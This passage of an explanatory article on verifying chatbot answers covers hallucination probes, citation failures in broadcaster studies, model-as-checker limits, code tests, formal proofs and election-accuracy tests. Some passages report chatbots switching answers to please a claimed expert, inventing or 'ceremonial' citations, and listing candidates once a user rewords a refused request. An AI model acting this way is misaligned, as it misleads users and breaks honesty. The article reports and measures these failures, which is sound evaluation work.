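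The same probes failed when the model gave a false answer to please someone. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular option. They collected the cases where the model switched to that option. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on these cases, little better than chance. They did better on versions of the model without post-training, though still not well. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together worked on all of them, so the activations hold the relevant information. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and likewise finds that they differ mainly in the examples used to train them, so a list of a probe's training data is more informative than a label such as "lie detector".

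### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on mistakes that models had made. They asked models for long, detailed replies on law, medicine, biography and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in the replies and labelled it as supported or not. The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

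On long replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe trained to detect invented details reached an AUROC of 0.87. Small adjustments to the model during training raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes did as well on medical questions they hadn't been trained on, and they could also detect wrong answers to maths problems (0.86 for the linear probe). Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long text.

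These scores overstate how useful the probes would be in practice. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of real details, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented ones. In a reply with 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, the probe would flag seven invented ones and nine real ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. In another experiment, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Cutting false answers by a meaningful amount also meant losing about half of the right answers.

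Probes also work on text written by a different model, usually with only a small loss of accuracy. So a user could, in principle, run a commercial chatbot's reply through an open model with a probe attached. This works less well when the chatbot is the stronger model, perhaps because the open model lacks the facts needed to recognise a true answer.

### A right answer inside a wrong one

As Calderon and colleagues found, leading models fail to recall many facts they have stored. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for traces of the right answer as a model starts to give a wrong one. They put 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When a model failed, they checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher in its middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type. For a question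 about a birthplace, the alternatives would be other people's birthplaces.

When the researchers compared the running state directly with the vocabulary, the right answer ranked first in 23% to 42% of failures. With a trained probe, the range was narrower, at 27% to 31%. Some of these successes are luck, since a random choice among nine candidates is right 11% of the time. A similar probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10% to 15% of failures. The evidence is the gap between the two probes, which was 14 to 21 points depending on the model. Which failures were readable also varied by method, and only 10% to 16% of failures were readable with all three methods the researchers tried.

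A trace of the right answer in a middle layer may be too weak to affect the output, or later layers may override it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model knew the answer and said something else. When the researchers raised the right answer's support in the final state to the level typical of successful replies, the model produced the right first token in more than 80% of failures. But the complete answer was right in only 30% to 38%, and failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others.

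The method can't serve as a lie detector or a source of corrections, because the researchers had to know the right answer before they could look for it.

### When every signal looks healthy

Each method suits certain errors. Repeated answers are good for catching guesses, such as an obscure birthday that changes with every attempt. Token probabilities can show the same doubt with less computation, if someone looks at the token where the model made the guess. Probes have given the best results so far for invented names and citations in long replies. Stated confidence is most useful for ranking one model's answers on one kind of task, where its past confidence figures can be compared with whether its answers were correct.

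An answer that changes to suit the user is harder to catch. Asking a question ten times won't help if the question includes the user's opinion, because that opinion pushes every reply the same way. Questions with a misleading detail, like the one about walking to the car wash, may also get the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The hardest case is a falsehood that the model learned from its training text. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover it, and *From Tokens to Semantics* notes that consistently confident errors are still hard to identify. Suppose a biography gives a minor composer's birthday as 3 July instead of 5 July, and dozens of websites copy the mistake. A model trained on those sites might give "3 July" a probability of 97%. Ten repeated answers would agree, so the semantic entropy would be zero. If someone asked how sure it was, the model might well say 95%.

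Better calibration wouldn't solve this. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on five of every 100 answers it gives with 95% confidence, and the confidence score is the same for those five as for the rest. Guo and Li's work on limited memory suggests that some errors of this kind would remain even if the training text were flawless.

A probe has a slightly better chance of catching the error, since it learns from examples of confident mistakes and might pick up a pattern they share. But the activations for the composer's birthday would probably look like those for any other well-documented date. If the probe's developers had checked their training labels by searching the web, they could have marked 3 July as correct. Finding the error would take a source that wasn't copied from the biography, such as a birth certificate.

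## Checking an answer against sources, tests and proofs

A birth certificate shows if a chatbot gave the right birthday for a composer, regardless of whether the model remembered the date, guessed it or learned it from a website that had copied a mistake. Such checks can still go wrong, mostly because people check a slightly different claim from the one in the answer, or rely on evidence that contains the same mistake.

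### One claim at a time

Even a short reply usually makes several claims, and some can be true while others are false. Suppose a chatbot writes that Austin has been the capital of Texas since 1839, that it has more people than any other state capital, and that most Texans think it has the state's best live music. Splitting this reply into claims that could be true or false on their own works better than judging it as a whole. The checker can then decide what evidence would settle each claim before looking for it.

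| Claim | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austin is the capital of Texas | An atlas | True |
| It has been the capital since 1839 | A history of the Texas government | Partly true: the government left in 1842 and came back in 1845 |
| No other state capital has more people | Census figures for all 50 capitals | False: Phoenix has more |
| Most Texans think it has the best live music in the state | A survey that asked Texans | Unsettled, unless someone has run such a survey |

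Checking a claim works better when the evidence is chosen before searching, because a search for the claim's own words tends to turn up pages that repeat it. Someone who searches for "Austin largest state capital" may well find a page with the same mistake. A census table would show that Phoenix has more people, even if the searcher hadn't thought of Phoenix.

The claim about live music should stay on the list, marked as unsettled. Dropping it would make the reply look better checked than it is. Calling it false would also be wrong, because the lack of a survey isn't evidence of what Texans think.

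The evidence also has to be independent, so the dozens of websites that copied the composer's birthday from one biography count as a single source.

All this checking takes longer when an answer makes more claims. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues split biographies written by chatbots into short claims and checked each one against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. Today's models do far better, but long replies remain risky. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a reply with 30 claims has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing no mistakes. In practice, one false claim often leads to another, so mistakes are concentrated in fewer replies and the share with none is higher than 55%. When there isn't time to check every claim, it makes sense to start with the ones that would change what the reader does.

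### How a citation gets into an answer

Retrieval seems to offer a shortcut, because the chatbot finds the evidence itself. Software turns the question into search queries, fetches pages, cuts them into passages and adds the passages that best match the question to the model's input. If the input contains a date, for example, the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights. This helps a great deal with rare facts and recent events.

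However, the passages are only more tokens, and the model can misread them or fall back on what it learned in training. In late May 2025, someone asked Microsoft's Copilot who the Pope was. It named Francis, though the same reply gave the date of his death, 21 April 2025. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. The study also contains good examples of how citations fail.

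Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all sometimes produced credible-looking links to pages that didn't exist, including some on broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed stories. Readers can find a dead link by clicking on it, but it may also mean that a real page has moved.

More often the page is real but doesn't support the claim. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, and many of its numbers were in neither of the two sources it cited. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about this on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not.

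The mismatch between an answer and its source can be small enough to miss on a quick reading. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited quoted the leader as saying that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Searching the cited page for the exact quotation or number is a quick way to find such errors.

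A cited page can also support the claim but be wrong or out of date. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article that reported one. Perplexity took claims about Tesla from a satirical column and presented them as fact. Clicking on the link can make things worse, because the reader finds the claim on the page and stops checking. The reader can discover the problem only by checking the date, the type of page or a second source.

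Finally, a system may form its answer first and add the citation afterwards, and some are designed to search for pages that match what the model has already written. Such a citation doesn't show where the answer came from, just as the best document to cite for a fact may have had little effect on the model's training. It can still be good evidence if the page is reliable. But a search for pages that support an answer can also find support for a false one, such as the websites that give the wrong birthday for the composer.

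Readers usually can't tell at what point a system attached a citation. Some lists of sources, however, contain pages that can't have contributed much to the answer. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico had become the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine VRT pages and referred to three of them. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

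Few people would notice problems with a chatbot's sources. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

### What the broadcasters measured

Twenty-two broadcasters, working in 14 languages across 18 countries, took part in the EBU study. In late May and early June 2025, they put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising. According to the German broadcaster DW, the journalists didn't know which chatbot had written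 which answer.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but not all of those answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
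| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total. Without it, an average of about 34% of answers would have a significant problem of any kind, and 18% would have a significant sourcing problem. More than half of Gemini's answers credited a broadcaster with information but linked to another source's page or gave no working link. The EBU suggests that the request to use a broadcaster's material may have caused this. If so, ordinary questions would produce fewer such answers. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

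How often answers had problems depended as much on the question as on the chatbot. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Answers tended to be worse when the facts were still changing or when the chatbot had to separate facts from opinions.

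The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a change to attribute to chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The earlier round used paid versions of three of the chatbots, so the comparison may understate the improvement. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by December 2026. The percentages describe products that are now several generations old, so the kinds of failure are a better guide to what readers should look for today.

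Researchers have also found unsupported citations in medicine and law, where they can do more harm. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked whether the cited sources supported the replies. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of replies. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A language model did most of the checking, and doctors who reviewed its work largely agreed with it. In law, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve real cases. Retrieval reduced the number of invented cases, but the tools still gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support their answer, in 17% to 33% of responses.

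Chatbots may also cite a narrow range of news sources. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports on a British study of more than 2,500 links that four AI tools gave in response to news questions. On average, 34% of each tool's links to news outlets went to a single outlet. The BBC, which tries to block AI companies' crawlers, did not appear in ChatGPT or Gemini but was Perplexity's most cited news source. Several links in one answer may therefore come from one newsroom, and licensing deals and blocked crawlers can affect which newsroom that is.

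### Asking another model

People often paste a chatbot's answer into a second chatbot and ask whether it's right. This makes sense if judging an answer is easier than producing one, as it is for some problems. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Facts are different, because no calculation can show that Paris is the capital of France. A model that judges the statement "Paris is the capital of France" has to recognise the pair, whereas a model asked for the capital of France has to produce the name. People tend to find recognising a name easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) examines whether this holds for language models and how the gap arises.

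Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten versions of each. They then trained eight open models from four families on these sentences. Every model learned to judge the facts before it learned to produce them. At some stages of training, a model could pick out the right cure well above chance but could almost never name it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

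Next, the researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences didn't mark the old answer as wrong, and news reports seldom do either. Asking a model "Is this person the current chancellor?" is therefore a poor check, since the model may also say yes for the previous chancellor.

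Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models. They asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right about half the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a game and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only Bob's 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, so they can at least tell that they need to look the score up.

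Someone with a single answer in hand gets less from the same checker. If a share *r* of the answers they might bring to it are right, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.80\,r}{0.80\,r+0.12\,(1-r)}$$

A checker's approval is least reliable on the questions where chatbots make the most mistakes. If a checker approves 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, and half of all the answers are right, then 87% of the answers it approves are right (0.40/0.46). If only one answer in ten is right, that share falls to 43% (0.08/0.188), so most approved answers are wrong.

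The 12% may also be too low for real mistakes. The researchers made up the wrong scores, while a chatbot's own mistakes tend to be answers that models find plausible. In another test, they asked models whether a song held a particular place in the American charts in a given week. Models rejected a random song from the top ten more often than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference to their overall accuracy as judges, and it made the OpenAI models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

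A second model is also less independent than a second person with a different reference book. Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so they share some of its errors. On stock market closing prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Suppose each model is wrong on 8% of questions. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong on 8% of the questions the first got wrong. At twice that rate, it would be wrong on 16% of them. It would still be right on most of them, so consulting it is worthwhile. It would be far less useful for the composer's birthday, because both models would probably have been trained on the same mistaken websites. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a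 question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Chatbots used as judges can be biased, too. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then asked again with the answers in the opposite order. It gave the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases. Newer models are more consistent, but it is still easy to ask in both orders and to avoid revealing which answer one prefers. Asking for a page that would settle the question is even better, because a person can open and read it.

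### Running the program

A person can test a chatbot's code by running it on inputs for which they know the right output and checking whether it produces that output. The result doesn't depend on how confident the chatbot sounded or how well it explained the code.

However, tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by 4. The program is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so a person could test it on every year they have lived through and find nothing wrong. But century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the program wrongly counts 1900 and 2100 as leap years.

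Random tests can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it, and 300 tests have about a 5% chance. The leap-year fault is easier to find by asking which cases might be exceptions, which takes some knowledge of the calendar.

A program can pass weak tests and still be wrong. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, and the share of model-written programs that passed fell by up to 29%.

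If a chatbot writes both a program and its tests, the same mistake can affect both. A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year will write a faulty program and a test that the program passes. The user should therefore supply at least some of the expected results from a source other than the model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some mathematical answers are as easy to check as a multiplication. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a polynomial function moves points in a space, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can move every point back. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, the counterexample's formula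 was short enough to fit in a social media post.

A function can't be reversed if it sends two points to the same place. Squaring sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so nobody can tell from the 9 alone which number was squared. To check a counterexample, a reader works out the determinant, confirms that it's constant, and puts in two points that give the same output. Algebra software does this almost at once. Mathematicians needed much more effort to check the many claimed proofs of the conjecture, all of which turned out to contain subtle errors.

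Most mathematical results rest on long arguments instead of one formula, and for these a proof checker can do the same job. The proof that Anthropic released on 2 December 2026 for the invariant subspace problem is a striking case. Imagine rotating ordinary three-dimensional space about an axis. Most points move, but the axis as a whole stays where it is, so mathematicians call it an invariant subspace. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, a well-behaved rule for moving its points, leaves some smaller closed part in place besides the single point zero. ("Closed" means that the part includes every point its members get arbitrarily close to.)

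Several mathematicians had announced that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen presented a proof in January 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found within days, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for a broader class of spaces, posted another proof in 2023, which other mathematicians did not accept. Ghatasheh (2024), in *Refuting a recent proof of the Invariant Subspace Problem*, found an error in yet another. Claude proved in five pages that the answer is no, by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

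The release included a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a fairly small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier results or from a few basic axioms. This check doesn't require understanding why the argument works. It also rejects gaps, which have caused many human proofs to fail, however persuasive the writing around them.

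A proof checker's kernel could have a fault, so it helps to use more than one. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof from its source files and running it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. The proof used only the three standard axioms and contained no steps marked "to be filled in". The auditors also tested whether one checker would reject a faulty proof by giving it a version with a necessary axiom missing, and it did.

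None of this checking required knowing how the model found the argument. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal Claude model found the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading a construction from a related OpenAI result. That helps to explain where the idea came from, but the checkers would have accepted the same file from any source. We can therefore be almost certain that the theorem is true while knowing very little about the computation that produced the proof.

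### Whether the proof answers the question

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement is true, but not that it matches the question people meant to ask, because that question exists only in ordinary language. Small differences between the statement and the question can matter a great deal.

Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem* states the problem formally and requires the space to have at least two dimensions. A one-dimensional space has no smaller subspace except the point zero, so every operator on it would count as a counterexample. Without this condition, a computer could produce a valid proof in a line or two that didn't answer the intended question.

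The type of space matters too, because Enflo and Charles Read showed in the 1980s that the answer is no for Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. A Lean file with "Banach" in place of "Hilbert" would only repeat their result. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper, and it lists the differences. For instance, the two versions use different kinds of limit to construct the operator. Such differences affect the proof but not the theorem, which states only that an operator of this kind exists.

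People therefore have to read the statement. Go Check Yourself traced every term in it back to its definition and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The auditors also removed the word "closed", and the altered proof failed, as it should. The answer to the problem changes without that word, because any operator leaves some non-closed part of the space in place. Applying the operator again and again to one point and taking all the finite combinations of the results gives such a part.

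This reading is manageable when the statement is short. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a harder case, in which the company used Claude to write a formal proof about a cryptographic protocol. People did most of their work on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. Stating a mathematical theorem may take a few lines, but stating a full protocol can take a thousand, and a mistake in any of them could mean that the proof is about the wrong protocol.

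### What is cheap to check and what isn't

Formal proof is the strongest check but not always the easiest, and most questions can't be put in a form that can be proved. A person's birthday, for example, can't be derived from axioms. The table starts with the answers that take the least work to check.

| Kind of answer | How to check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A solution that can be put back into the problem, such as the factors of a number | Do the calculation | Seconds |
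| A well-documented fact | Look it up in a reliable source | A minute or two |
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | Computer time, and an expert to read the statement |
| A computer program | Run it on known cases | Thinking of cases that might break it |
| A long factual reply | Check each claim separately | Grows with every claim |
| An obscure fact | Find an original record | Hours or days, and the record may not exist |
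| A summary | Compare it with the original | Reading the original, then judging what matters |
| A forecast | Wait for the outcome | Time, and many similar forecasts |
| Advice | Check the facts behind it | No check covers the rest |

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out an exception that matters to the reader. Comparing each sentence with the source can reveal false statements, but not omissions. To find those, the reader has to read the whole document, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Even then, two careful readers may disagree about what the summary should have included.

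Nobody can check a forecast when checking would be most useful, before the outcome is known. If a chatbot gives a company a 70% chance of surviving the next five years and the company fails in the third, that one failure doesn't show that the forecast was bad. As with any stated confidence, judging the forecast takes many similar forecasts with known outcomes. Until those are available, a reader can check only the figures that went into the forecast, such as the company's debts.

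Advice is also hard to check, because it depends on what a person wants as well as on what will happen. Someone whose chatbot recommends turning down a job in another city can check the salary, rents and commute. But if they follow the advice, they will never find out how the job would have gone.

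## Deciding how far to rely on a chatbot

Few people have time to check every answer a chatbot gives them, so they need a rule for which answers to accept unchecked. A sensible rule depends on how often the chatbot is wrong on that kind of question, how much a mistake would cost, and how long a check takes. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds a mistake, and an unnoticed mistake would waste an hour. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, checking saves time on average when

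$$60\,p > 2$$

which means whenever *p* is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. When a mistake could cost someone their vote or their health, checking is worthwhile at much lower error rates. The costs are usually easy to guess, but *p* is not.

### What a sample can show

To estimate *p*, a person can ask the chatbot questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Suppose it gets 14 out of 100 wrong. The best estimate is 14%, but another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a different count. A true error rate below 7.9% would produce 14 or more errors in less than 2.5% of such samples, and a rate above 22.4% would produce 14 or fewer in less than 2.5%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 22%.

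Larger samples narrow the range slowly. The usual measure of how much an estimated rate varies from sample to sample is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of answers. For 14 errors in 100, it is about 3.5 percentage points, and the range extends roughly two standard errors each way. Halving it takes four times as many questions. With 56 errors in 400 answers, the range is about 11% to 18%.

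As with random tests of a program, 300 chatbot answers without a mistake make an error rate much above 1% unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. A chatbot that is wrong 0.5% of the time would get a perfect score in 22% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of answers in an error-free test gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible.

Small error rates also add up over many claims. If an answer makes twenty independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 67%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would need to be about 99.7% likely to be right. Testers would have to check nearly 1,200 claims without finding an error to show that a chatbot is that accurate.

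These calculations also assume that the test answers are independent. A tester who asks ten questions in ten wordings each gets 100 answers, but a model that gets a question wrong in one wording may get it wrong in all ten. In the extreme case, the 100 answers contain no more information than ten would, and one error in ten answers is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

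Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews) on questions voters ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives the results for October. Voting rules make a good test because they have official answers and mistakes can be serious. In one case, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

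The chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated 13.9% of the time. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. But a user's risk depended heavily on which chatbot they used. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

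The rate for one chatbot is more useful to its users than the average, but it comes from a smaller sample. With 50 answers per chatbot, for example, the results would be compatible with rates of about 21% to 49% for Claude, 13% to 38% for Copilot and 3% to 22% for ChatGPT. That would be good evidence that Claude did worse than ChatGPT, but not that it did worse than Copilot.

Anthropic objected that part of the research used its API, which lets software send questions to a model without the consumer app. Some of Claude's main safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The concern is reasonable because the product around a model can affect its answers. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared the API with the web interface in a separate internal study and found the results comparable. That addresses the objection directly, but results described as "comparable" could still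 differ by a fairly large amount. If the study compared 50 answers from each interface, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, when researchers tested its Llama 2 model on questions about voting. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers and said that most replies from Meta AI, its product for the public, referred people to election authorities. Someone who wants to know how a consumer app performs should test the app, even if that means typing the questions by hand.

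### When an error rate doesn't carry over

Even a large, careful test measures a chatbot's accuracy only on the questions it included. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 2% of common questions and 30% of obscure ones. A test in which nine out of ten questions are common would give an error rate of 4.8%. A user whose questions are obscure four times out of five would get wrong answers 24.4% of the time from the same chatbot. Separate error rates for common and obscure questions would let that user calculate the rate for their own mix.

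The election tests gave different results on how much the type of question matters. Innovating for the Public Good found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found more mistakes on voting logistics than on candidates. Assuming that either pattern holds for another subject, such as tax, would be risky.

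Rewording a question can also change the reply. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all declined at first. When the user claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list matching their politics, all but Gemini provided one. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found that rewording had no significant effect on recall of facts from Wikipedia. So wording may matter less for recall of simple facts than for whether a chatbot fulfills a request.

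The language of the question may matter too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation in London, tested six models on election questions about ten US states, collecting 400 responses from each. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports an average difference of 16% between performance in English and Spanish on some general questions. A test in English may therefore mislead people who use the same chatbot in Spanish. Settings such as web search and written reasoning can also make a difference, so a useful test has to use the person's normal settings.

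Companies also change their products while people are testing them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in a 20 October update that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. The figures NPR reported come from the same month, so ChatGPT's error rate may mix answers from before and after the change. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. If these changes worked, both chatbots made fewer errors by election day than the October rates indicate.

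A chatbot's answers can change when the web pages behind them change, even if the model stays the same. In late October, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false allegation against a Texas Senate candidate when the watchdog NewsGuard asked about it. AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and the tools cited the fact-checkers. The second result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle the next false claim in its first few hours, when few reliable pages exist.

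Published error rates also depend on what the testers count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers an earlier Forum AI test, from May, and MundoNow reports one by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute. Both tests' error rates are several times higher than the lowest one from Innovating for the Public Good.

| Test, 2026 | What counted | Share of answers |
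|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear factual error, on any election question | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear error or a misleading claim, on any election question | 10.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated information on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Brennan Center | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| Forum AI, four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
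| Forum AI, eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

Some of the gap may come from the length of the replies. A reply with more claims has more chances to contain an error, so a chatbot that writes longer replies can do worse on this measure even if each claim is just as likely to be accurate. The rise between Forum AI's two tests doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the second test covered a different set of models.

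A test can also measure completeness. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A reply that omitted the website would fail this test even if it stated every deadline correctly.

Someone who uses a chatbot for one kind of work can get a more relevant estimate of its error rate than any of these by testing it on their own past questions. They could collect 50 or 100 questions whose correct answers they have since confirmed, ask them in new conversations with their usual settings, and count the mistakes. Asking the same questions after an update would show which answers had changed. The test should include some questions whose answers surprised them, because a test of only easy questions will make the error rate look too low.

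### How readers judge an answer

Most people never run such a test and judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

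Each model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers got very little of it from the text.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This result needs some caution, because the researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM2 on 50%. Readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. Their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because the models' low accuracy on these questions doesn't by itself explain it.

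In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and the typical short one 34. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but didn't help them spot wrong answers. The AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

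Phrases about certainty strongly affected readers' trust, which was much lower when an answer began with "I am not sure". The researchers then looked only at the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's measured confidence. In those, readers' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one. But a reader with access to other sources could use the warning to decide what to look up.

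Those models are old, but later trials also found that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

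Sources may help only if people open them. Also in 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot replies with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Even random citations raised people's trust in the replies, but people who checked the citations trusted the replies less. Since few people regularly click through from chatbots to the sources, most readers probably find cited replies more trustworthy without checking the citations.

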